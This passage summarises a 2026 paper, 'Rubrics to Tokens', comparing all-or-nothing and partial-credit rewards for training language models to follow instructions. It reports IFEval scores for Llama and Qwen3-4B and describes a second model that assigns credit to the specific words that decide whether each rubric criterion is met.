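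*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) found a less consistent difference. On IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model followed every instruction in 76.2% of prompts after all-or-nothing training and 68.2% after training on the share of instructions met, though the second run had become unstable. Qwen3-4B scored 83.0% with the all-or-nothing reward and 84.3% with the share. Two answers that meet entirely different halves of a rubric earn the same share, so the reward doesn't show which criteria were met. To address this, the paper adds a second model that predicts which words determine whether the answer meets each criterion, so that training can give those words more of the credit or blame. Combining this with the all-or-nothing reward raised the scores to 79.5% for Llama and 85.2% for Qwen3-4B.
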